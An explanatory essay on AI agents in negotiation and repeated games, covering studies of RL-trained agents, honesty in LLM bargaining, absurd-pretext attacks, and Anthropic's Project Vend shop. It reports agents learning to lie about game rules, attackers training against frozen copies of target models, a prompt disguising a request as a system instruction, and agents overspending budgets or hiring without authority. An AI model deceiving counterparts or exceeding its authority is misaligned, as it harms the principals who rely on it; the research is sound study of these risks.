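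*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they faced a computer. The result reversed when students knew this and played 500 rounds. The extortionate program then averaged 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Neither condition was enough alone. The likely reason for the reversal is that people resent unfairness less from a machine and need time to discover that giving in raises their own score.

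An AI buying agent could easily end up in those students' position. It may deal with a seller's software hundreds of times, and if it is told to maximise profit, it has no obvious reason to reject 1.6 just because the other side gets 2.2. This extrapolates from human experiments, however, and a model that has picked up human ideas of fairness might well refuse.

Extortion works best for a player that commits to it and faces a partner that adapts. Two extortioners withhold from each other, so the strategy does worse as it spreads. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart, 2013) found that generous zero-determinant strategies take over in all but the smallest evolving populations. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed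 only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. In other games, the attempts just destroyed cooperation.

### What training for profit does

The strategies so far are short rules that people wrote. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies what language models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes those that earned more reward more likely.

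Their main game, Trust-and-Split, has ten rounds. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player receives rock, paper or scissors, and under the usual rules, each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither knows the other's hand, so each first sends a message, which may be a lie. Then both state how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both hands and claims become public before the next round.

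The best joint plan is to tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever has the upper hand. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, and since each has the upper hand in half the rounds, each averages 50 points a round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points in half the rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of 27.5. A player never does worse in a single round by claiming everything, so the game is a social dilemma.

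Piche and colleagues first had copies of a model play each other, with each player rewarded only for its own points. They tried models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on Trust-and-Split, on a similar game without messages, and on a prisoner's dilemma with disguised labels. Every model ended up greedy in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the players told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

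Models' initial cooperative habits therefore don't protect them from learning to be greedy. The training treated the other player as part of the environment and favoured whatever earned more against it, which in these games is greed. It didn't reward harming the other player in itself. A company that trains its negotiating agent on profit alone may produce the dishonest counterpart that other companies have to worry about.

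Piche and colleagues also trained cooperators by rewarding each player for the two players' combined points. The cooperators averaged 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum. Against the greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents averaged 50.6. The cooperators could have averaged 10 points more, or 27.5, by being greedy too.

Against a player that always claimed everything, a cooperator would have averaged 25 by telling the truth, claiming all the coins when it had the upper hand and claiming none when it had the lower one. The trained cooperators averaged less, so they must have claimed too little even when they had the upper hand and the coins were worth more to them. They had learned to maximize the two players' total with partners that always did the same, and their training never taught them to stop when the other player didn't.

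### Training an attacker against a fixed model

Greedy play against a greedy partner yields only 27.5, so a greedy agent needs a softer partner to do better. Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against such a partner, OpenAI's much larger open model GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. Only the small model learned during the experiment. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to pull ahead, and the gap kept growing.

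The smaller model learned, among other things, to lie about the rules. When it held the losing hand, it sometimes told the larger model that its hand was the winning one, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the larger model should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, though it could surely have ranked the hands correctly. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but did not mention that the other player might be lying. A trust game in which the experimenter states the rules could hardly have revealed this weakness.

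Training made the small model lie more often because lying earned points, though the researchers had not told it to lie. Against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, another attacker learned the same kind of trick after about 150 steps, but the researchers ran that experiment only once. Each attack took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, and the one on GPT-5 nano also cost about $300 in access fees. That attack needed only the model's replies, so keeping a model's internal workings secret does not prevent it.

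Both targets date from 2025 and used little reasoning, and either would have caught the lie if it had checked the claim. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether this trick would work on a current frontier model at full effort. The method is more worrying than the trick because it can be repeated on future models.

Reinforcement learning is easier against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, because the opponent's weaknesses stay the same. When two players learn at once, each has to adapt to the other's changes. Game theorists have known this for some time. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 fixed opponents, and the trained strategies won standard tournaments against those same opponents.

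Probing an opponent normally has a drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three well-chosen moves would be enough to tell nine well-known strategies apart, but the first of them is a defection. One of the nine, Grim, never cooperates again after a defection, so the probe ends any chance of mutual cooperation with it. For this reason, the designer of one winning tournament entry chose a gentler but less accurate test.

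An attacker can avoid this problem by practising on a private copy of the target's model. It can cheat the copy, start again with a fresh one that has no memory of the attempt, and approach the real buyer only when the method works. The attacks on the copies don't make the real buyer more careful, so the method can keep working until an update fixes the weakness.

### Teaching a model to reciprocate

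Piche and colleagues then tried to train agents that cooperate without being easily exploited. Instructing a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two coin-and-item games. They instead adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) to language models.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training strengthens or weakens an action in round t according to its advantage, A₁(t), which measures how much better the agent did after that action than it usually does. Advantage Alignment replaces this number with

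A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …].

The first term is the agent's own advantage, as before. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round, so it is positive if the partner did better than usual. The bracket adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, so it is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes recent rounds count for more. β sets the weight of everything after the first term, so β = 0 gives ordinary training.

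If the agent holds the lower hand and lets its partner have the coins, the agent loses 2 and the partner gains 6, so A₁(t) = −2 and A₂(t) = 6. With β and γ set to 1 for simplicity, if earlier rounds left the agent 1 ahead, the total is −2 + 6 × 1 = 4, and the training makes this choice more likely. If earlier rounds left it 1 behind, the total is −2 + 6 × (−1) = −8, and the training discourages the choice. Ordinary training would have discouraged it by 2 in both cases. Grabbing the coins reverses the signs, so the training encourages grabbing after bad treatment and discourages it after good treatment.

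The agent reciprocates without a written rule, and it does so for its own benefit. The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever benefits itself most, so rewarding good treatment makes it the better choice for the partner. β needs to be set carefully, because when it was too high, the agents found that they could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

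The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
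| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy agent, the reciprocating agent earned 1.3 points a round less than it would have by being greedy itself, while the unconditional cooperator earned 10 less. But the reciprocating agent averaged 41.6 points when paired with another reciprocating agent. In one transcript, it claimed more after its partner had been greedy, then went back to cooperating two rounds later, when the partner did.

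Piche and colleagues also repeated their attack by freezing the reciprocating agents and training new opponents to maximize their own reward against them. These opponents learned to cooperate. This is much better evidence of robustness than the scores against ready-made greedy agents, because the new opponents could have learned to exploit a weakness but earned more reward by cooperating. A weakness may still exist, since the opponents were small models with a limited training budget and the paper gives no worst-case guarantee.

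The training was also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs turned greedy, and the averages include both. If those two earned 27.5 against agents like themselves, the other six averaged about 46, so the successful runs cooperated better than the averages in the table indicate. The greedy runs may also have slightly raised the figure of 26.2, since a greedy agent is hard to exploit. Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model began to produce malformed output. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo3, so the method may still transfer, but so far all the successes come from Qwen-2.5.

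In the last row of the table, reciprocating agents took advantage of unconditional cooperators, though much less than the greedy agents did. In the similar game without messages, the reciprocating agents averaged 134 and the cooperators 103. Tit-for-tat never does this, because it cooperates for as long as its partner does, but an agent that learns from results can discover that some partners never retaliate. This may please the agent's principal, but anyone still using an unconditionally cooperative agent is at risk from reciprocating agents as well as greedy ones.

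Trust-and-Split also makes reciprocity much easier by revealing both hands after every round. The agent can detect a lie about a hand immediately and punish it in the next round. A company, by contrast, may not discover for months that a supplier has been padding its invoices, and it can't retaliate until it does.

### One-off deals and new names

Reciprocity deters exploitation only if the counterpart expects another round. In a one-off purchase, δ is zero, well below the threshold of 1/2, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter the seller. Tit-for-tat doesn't protect the buyer either, because it always cooperates on the first move.

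Tit-for-tat doesn't protect a buyer from a seller that changes its name before every deal. Suppose the wholesaler from the start of this section cheats the buyer ten times, each time under a new company name. The tit-for-tat buyer treats each deal as a first round and pays, so it ends up with 0 and the wholesaler with 30, the same result as if the buyer cooperated unconditionally. The buyer's record of past cheating doesn't help because the wholesaler never reuses a name. Software that can register accounts and write its own sales messages can easily trade under new names.

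Language models also cooperate much less when partners change. Tewolde and colleagues had models play four dilemmas with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. The models captured 59 per cent of the available gain from cooperation when they played repeatedly with the same partner. With a new partner each round, they captured 32 per cent when they could see the partner's recent record, and 23 per cent when they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners. A reputation system can in principle replace a shared history, but these models made poor use of one.

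Multiple identities can also work together. In one of the tournaments held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, a team from Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 accepted strategies. Its programs recognised each other by an agreed sequence of opening moves. Most then let one chosen program exploit them and defected against everyone else, and the chosen program won. An honest entrant saw only a series of apparently unrelated opponents.

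A wholesaler can exploit tit-for-tat even in a lasting relationship under one name, because tit-for-tat ignores the size of an order. Suppose δ is 0.8 and one order is m times the usual size. A wholesaler that keeps the money without delivering gains m. To restore cooperation, it only has to ship one ordinary order without payment, which costs it 2 in the next round, or 1.6 after allowing for the chance that there won't be one. Cheating is therefore profitable on any order more than 1.6 times the usual size. A wholesaler could deliver $500 of snacks every week for a year, keep the money for a $50,000 Christmas order, and win back a tit-for-tat buyer with $500 of free snacks.

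## Bargaining over price

A wholesaler that delivers every order can still take money from the vending company by overcharging. Suppose the company's old wholesaler sells a case of snacks for $100. The company gains by switching only if it pays less, so $100 is its reservation price, the worst price it would accept. The new wholesaler could sell the same case to another customer for $60, so its reservation price is $60. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both sides better off than walking away. This interval is the range of possible agreement, and its width, $40, is the surplus the two sides have to divide.

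The usual benchmark for an even division is the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. At a price of p, the company gains 100 − p and the wholesaler gains p − 60. The product (100 − p)(p − 60) is largest at p = 80, where each side gains $20.

Prices are easier to compare on a scale where 0 is the seller's reservation price and 1 is the buyer's. On this scale, $80 is 0.5, $95 is 0.875 and $110 is 1.25. A price above 1 is exploitation rather than just a bad bargain, because the company would have done better with its safe alternative.

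Each side usually knows only its own reservation price. Game theory predicts that a side that knows both will take most of the surplus. If the wholesaler knew the company would pay up to $100, and the company didn't know the wholesaler would accept $60, the wholesaler could ask for $99 and refuse to go lower. A buyer that also believed everything the wholesaler said about its own costs would seem certain to overpay.

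### Misleading sellers and winning buyers

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Alibaba's small open model Qwen3.5-9B. Each model bargained against a copy of itself over ten groceries, such as rice, bananas and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a price and a short message. As soon as the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If that never happened, both got nothing.

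Each trial used new, randomly drawn reservation prices. For rice, the seller's was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a profitable deal was always possible. The four information conditions were that both sides knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other side's price still knew the range it was drawn from. Each model played 80 trials per condition, or 320 in total.

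GPT-5.2, which had access to the true prices, then scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4 in conversations from the three conditions in which somebody lacked information. An honesty score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading claims that are technically true, 2 means keeping quiet about inconvenient facts, and 4 means helping the other side even against one's own interest. A credulity score of 0 means dismissing or questioning everything, 2 means weighing claims critically, 3 means tending to trust without pushing back, and 4 means trusting even against one's own interest.

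The table covers the two conditions in which only one side knew both prices. The first figure in each cell is for an informed seller facing an uninformed buyer, and the second is for the reverse.

| Model | Informed side's honesty | Uninformed side's credulity | Uninformed side's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 | 70% / 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 | 69% / 64% |
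| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 | 66% / 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 | 59% / 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 | 58% / 64% |

The informed agents misled their partners, usually without lying outright, and the uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. But the uninformed side got more than half of the surplus with every model, whether it was buying or selling, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When both sides knew both prices, buyers got 50 to 56 per cent of the surplus.

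### Why ignorance paid

In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' results, when the seller was informed and the buyer was not, the average price was below the equal split by 8 to 21 per cent of the surplus, which favoured the buyer. The researchers give two explanations for the uneven prices, and only one fits these results. The other, given in their discussion of the honesty scores, is that informed agents deceive credulous uninformed ones into making concessions, which would have raised the price here.

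Their conclusion offers a better explanation. The informed side's claims were not convincing enough to move the price, while the uninformed side opened with an extreme offer and made no claim to support it, so the informed side had nothing to dispute.

Rough arithmetic supports this. In a typical sale of rice, the seller's reservation price is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, so an equal split is $2.10. An informed seller knows that the buyer shouldn't pay more than $2.55, so it opens there. The buyer knows only the seller's range, so it opens at the bottom of that range, $1.20, which is far less than the seller could accept. If both concede at the same pace, they meet at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75 per cent of the surplus. Against an informed buyer, an uninformed seller would open at $3.00 and also get 75 per cent. If both sides are informed, or neither is, their opening offers are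 equally extreme and they meet at $2.10.

Real agents don't all open at the extremes, but the results roughly follow this pattern in all four conditions. The main exception is that GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B sellers got somewhat more than half when neither side was informed. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four other models with human negotiators and also found that the models anchored at the extremes of the range of possible agreement, regardless of how strong their position was.

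These results don't show that credulity is harmless. The researchers measured credulity but didn't vary it, and the credulous uninformed agents also had the advantage of an extreme opening offer. A more sceptical agent might have got 80 per cent instead of 70. The credulity scores may also partly reflect tone, since an agent can sound trusting while bidding hard.

Lying may have gotten agents better prices in individual trials. In one, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30. The loaf sold for $2.30, which was 32 cents above the equal split, but a single trial can't show that the lie raised the price.

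The game also limited the damage a lie could do. The experimenter had told the buyer that the loaf was worth $2.64 to it, so the seller could mislead it only about how much lower the price might have been. The results are therefore evidence that a buyer loses little money by being mildly credulous about the seller's costs. They are little evidence about credulity in general, because a buyer deceived into paying for bread that doesn't exist loses the whole price.

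### A seller trained for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, to train an older small model, Qwen3-8B, to sell for profit. The reward was the seller's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The buyer was a copy of the same model without this training. The table shows how results changed in the training condition, where only the seller knew both reservation prices.

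| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price, on the scale from 0 to 1 | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Buyer's credulity score | +0.46 | no significant change |
| Share of trials that ended in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
| Seller's profit, as a share of the surplus | +0.31 | +0.18 |

The CISPO seller's average price was 1.025, just above the buyer's reservation price of 1. The buyer, which had earned 63 per cent of the surplus against the untrained seller, now lost about 3 per cent. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because the buyer could have bought the same goods for less on the open market. It is unclear how common such deals were, because the average excludes only prices above five times the buyer's limit, and a few very bad deals could have pushed it past 1.

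The sellers became less honest as their prices rose. Their lies may have contributed to the increase, but the sellers didn't need them to get higher prices. When the buyer knew the seller's reservation price and so could not be fooled about it, the price still rose by 0.48 for the CISPO seller and 0.37 for the GRPO seller. The CISPO seller also raised the price further than the GRPO seller without making the buyer more credulous.

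The rules of the game point to a simpler failure. A deal closes only when the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and the final price is the midpoint of the two, so a buyer that pays more than its limit must have bid above it, even though it knew the limit. In an example from a related run, where one model learned both roles, the seller's message was a bland remark about finding a fair price. The seller was asking $7.00 for salt that was worth $6.17 to the buyer, and the salt sold for $6.50.

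The buyer was a small model that ran without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models rarely make this mistake. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and 0.0 per cent for the flagship models.

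As in Trust-and-Split, nobody rewarded the model for lying. Training a buyer for profit had much the same effect as training a seller. The buyer got lower prices and became less honest. The more aggressive CISPO seller charged more than the GRPO seller but gained less from its training, probably because it lost more deals.

### Absurd pretexts

The lies in those trials were ordinary ones about sellers' costs. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a study by Huang, Payne and colleagues that Microsoft published in May 2026, examines much stranger ones. Its market has one buyer and one seller, with five turns to agree. The seller has ten coffee beans that it values at $4 each, and the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefits both.

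The researchers had a language model turn each of about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects ranging from game theory to Soviet history, into roughly a dozen bargaining tactics. This produced about 30,000 tactics, most of which a human seller would find ridiculous. In some, the buyer cites an invented treaty that caps the price of coffee. In others, the buyer makes up an emergency or claims that the payment system can't go any higher. A buyer running on GPT-5 then tried these tactics on three sellers.

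Gemini 2.5 Flash took a loss in 0.2 per cent of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 per cent and the small open model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent. When two GPT-5 agents bargained 1,000 times without special tactics, neither took a loss.

GPT-5's losses are unlikely to be due to chance. If it also took a loss 0.5 per cent of the time without the pretexts, the probability of seeing no losses in 1,000 negotiations would be less than 1 per cent. Qwen3-4B's result is harder to interpret because the study didn't test it without the pretexts. Liang and Xu found that weak models accept losing deals even when nobody is trying to trick them, so the pretexts may account for only part of the 17.1 per cent.

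Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the pretexts work because they are unfamiliar. Models learn from human writing, people's judgments about what looks threatening, and attacks that human testers think of. These sources mostly cover tricks that work on people. A model has therefore practiced refusing a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but not a treaty on coffee beans. Without a learned response, a helpful model engages with the story instead of dismissing it.

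This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate unfamiliarity. The baseline buyers had no special tactics, so they lacked both the absurd story and the pressure for a low price. A buyer that kept demanding $2 a bean without giving a reason might also have got a few losing deals. The researchers say that models resisted familiar tactics, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, but they give no loss rates for these. A better test would compare the same low offers made with an absurd story, a familiar story and no story.

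Sellers may also give in for reasons other than helpfulness. A seller that obeys an invented treaty may have believed the treaty was real. Other tactics, such as treating the sale as a hostage negotiation, require the seller only to play along, without believing any particular claim. The overall loss rates combine both kinds of tactic.

All three sellers are models from 2025, and newer ones have since appeared, so the percentages may be out of date. The average loss rate probably understates the risk from a persistent attacker, because it covers thousands of pretexts, most of which presumably never work, and an attacker would keep using the ones that do.

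### Strong agents against weak ones

An honest opponent can also cost an agent money by bargaining better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all since superseded, negotiate over cars, electronics and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and was told to get the lowest price it could. Each pair negotiated over 50 products at five budget levels, from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price.

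The researchers measured the cost of having a weaker agent by comparing other pairings with one in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average payment by 1 to 2 per cent, while replacing the seller lowered it by 7 to 14 per cent. These are changes in the sale price, so the percentage change in profit would be larger. If a dealer pays $18,000 for a car and normally sells it for $20,000, a 7 per cent price cut reduces the profit from $2,000 to $600.

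Agents also broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.8 per cent of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9 per cent of the time as a seller. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent paid $900. OpenAI's o3 was the best overall at getting good prices as a buyer and seller, but it went over budget 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

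Buyer agents went over budget only when their budget was below the retail price. In some of those cases there was no acceptable deal, and the agent should have walked away. The overspending looks more like a preference for reaching agreement than an inability to haggle, though poor arithmetic could also be involved.

Generous budgets caused a different problem. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some of that difference is automatic, because a buyer with little money can accept only a large discount. But several models with budgets above the retail price paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked about the budget early on. The buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then based its price on that figure.

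These buyers confused a budget with a reservation price. The budget is what the principal can afford, while the reservation price depends on what else is available. If a phone costs $1,000 in every shop, a buyer with a budget of $1,200 should still refuse to pay $1,100.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), stronger agents got better prices than weaker ones in a market for real belongings. Agents traded for 69 employees in four parallel markets. In one market, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and only that market's deals led to actual exchanges. In two of the others, some agents ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against an average price of about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so a principal may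 never notice that their agent bargains badly.

However, a stronger model doesn't always get the larger share. In the negotiations run by Liang and Xu, Alibaba's flagship Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships, while Google's kept 48 per cent. An agent can refuse every losing contract and still give away most of the gains.

### Warmth and toughness

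Agents that lose money because they are too accommodating might do better if they were tougher. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a relevant tournament, inspired by Axelrod's, in which participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then met each other in about 180,000 negotiations over a used table, a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt on two scales from 0 to 100, one for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and one for dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests).

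Warm agents reached more deals and earned more overall, but they didn't get better terms in the deals they reached. The table below converts the tournament's statistical estimates for the two price negotiations into the effect of scoring 50 points higher.

| Effect of 50 more points | Table, per negotiation | Table, per deal | Chair, per negotiation | Chair, per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +$6 | −$6 | +$3 | no clear effect |
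| Dominance | no clear effect | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |

Agents earned an average of about $37 per negotiation for the table and $28 for the chair, so these effects are noticeable. About a quarter of the table negotiations and a third of the chair negotiations ended without a deal. An agent that keeps the other side talking can therefore earn more overall, even if it earns less from each sale.

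Warm agents may have earned less per deal because they conceded more, or because they closed difficult deals that colder agents would have lost. Difficult deals tend to be less profitable. Participants also chose their own prompts, so the warm prompts may have been better or worse in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in earnings in the price negotiations.

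An agent can also be both warm and firm. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entrant called Therapist 2.0, which was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. An agent told to be ruthless did poorly because others kept walking away from it. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, warned that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are too poor for it to walk away.

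In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. But that market was small and its participants were colleagues, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

Instructions about personality can have much larger effects. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), buyers instructed to be highly agreeable in a refund negotiation gave up more than 40 per cent of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers gave up less than 10 per cent for most of the conversation. However, in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), pairs of disagreeable GPT-4o agents bargaining over consumer goods reached agreement only 1 per cent of the time.

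### Telling the causes apart

If the vending company's agent pays $110 for a case that it could have bought for $100, it may have bargained badly, believed something false or been too eager to please. Researchers can't tell which from the price alone, but they can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

Comparing different models under the same instructions and against an honest counterpart measures bargaining skill. The evidence here is fairly good, because weaker models did worse in several markets when nobody was trying to deceive them. These comparisons don't fully isolate skill, though, since the models may also differ in how readily they agree.

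The refund experiment isolated willingness to please by keeping the model the same and changing only its personality. Agents can also reveal their negotiating position by complying with a request, before they have made any bad offers. One successful tournament entrant disguised a request for its opponent's planned offers as a system instruction, and many opponents answered. The entrant claimed a lot of value, but its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the tournament.

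Testing whether an agent loses money because it believes false claims would require a counterpart to make the same offers with and without the lie, to the same model with the same instructions. Neither the grocery trials nor the coffee market included this comparison, so the evidence that lies cost an agent money in simple haggling is weaker than the evidence for the other two causes.

Lies could matter much more outside these experiments, most of which gave the agent a reservation price or a spending limit. A real buyer has to work out its reservation price from what it knows about the alternatives, and a dishonest wholesaler can lie about those. Suppose the wholesaler convinces the agent that the old wholesaler, who still charges $100 a case, now charges $130. The agent might then bargain hard, pay $120 and report a saving of $10, when the company has lost $20. A stronger negotiator that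 believed the same lie might get the price down to $110, and the company would still lose $10 on every case.

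## AI shopkeepers and AI shoppers

An AI shopkeeper has to use its own records to work out the lowest price it can accept, often while customers are asking for favours. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop for staff at the company's San Francisco office, selling real goods for real money.

In the first phase, in spring 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler, without telling the agent. Its customers were therefore the people who could exploit it, and Anthropic reports that they tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could.

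### How the shop lost money

The simplest method was to ask for a discount. The agent handed out many discount codes, and it let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. A small discount only reduces the profit on a sale, but a larger one can turn the sale into a loss. If the shop buys a drink for $2.40 and normally charges $3.00, a customer with 25 per cent off pays $2.25 and the shop loses 15 cents.

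One employee questioned the agent's 25 per cent staff discount, given that 99 per cent of its customers were staff. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It may have agreed with the employee because someone asked it to, as it had with everyone who wanted a discount.

The metal cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's worth. An employee light-heartedly requested one, others followed, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It then bought a lot of them to sell at a loss. Customers didn't have to lie or even haggle, because the agent itself offered the low price. A tougher negotiator that knew as little about its costs could have made the same mistake.

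Other failures involved no exploitation. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online in the US, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It did refuse requests that might hurt people, including orders for sensitive items and questions about how to make harmful substances, but not requests that would only hurt the shop's finances.

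### What the second phase fixed

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on 4.5. Anthropic revised its instructions and gave it better tools, but did not train a model for shopkeeping or add special defences against manipulation. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

The changes that helped most were mundane. Anthropic told the agent to research a product's price and delivery time before answering a request for it. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item. The agent could also create payment links and collect the money before ordering anything, which reduced the risk of customers not paying for what they had requested. Changes like these could have prevented most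 of the loss on the metal cubes without making the agent less eager to please.

Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25 per cent discount on a $3 drink costs the shop 75 cents, while a refund costs it the full $3, so one extra refund cancels the savings from four avoided discounts. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite the manager.

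The boss rejected more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, roughly 89 per cent of the total. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they had many of the same blind spots. A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Two checkers that each let through 10 per cent of bad requests would together let through only 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but still 10 per cent if their errors were identical.

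The model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Anthropic says better instructions helped curb discounts, but also that its staff had begun to tire of asking for them and had moved on to other tricks.

The agents' mistakes often involved claims that they could not check against the shop's records. During a vote on a name for the boss, an employee said that their whole part of the company had voted for one option, and the agent believed this without evidence. After another suggestion from the same employee, it announced that a colleague named Mihir had been elected the shop's actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in. When somebody reported thefts from the refrigerator, the agent tried, without authority, to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below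 California's minimum wage. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems stem from training models to be helpful, which led the agents to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This explanation fits the discounts and refunds well but the onion contract less well, since an agent that cared only about profit might not have known the law either. Testing it properly would require running the same shop with a model that had not been trained to be helpful.

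### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the setups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the trial lasted three weeks. The agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 without approval.

Some reporters invented business reasons for purchases. TechEBlog's *Anthropic AI Vending Machine* describes how one convinced the agent that buying a PlayStation 5 would be a marketing coup. Fact-checking would not have exposed this claim, because it was an opinion about marketing rather than a false statement of fact. The agent would have had to consider whether a games console could earn back several hundred dollars for an office snack machine.

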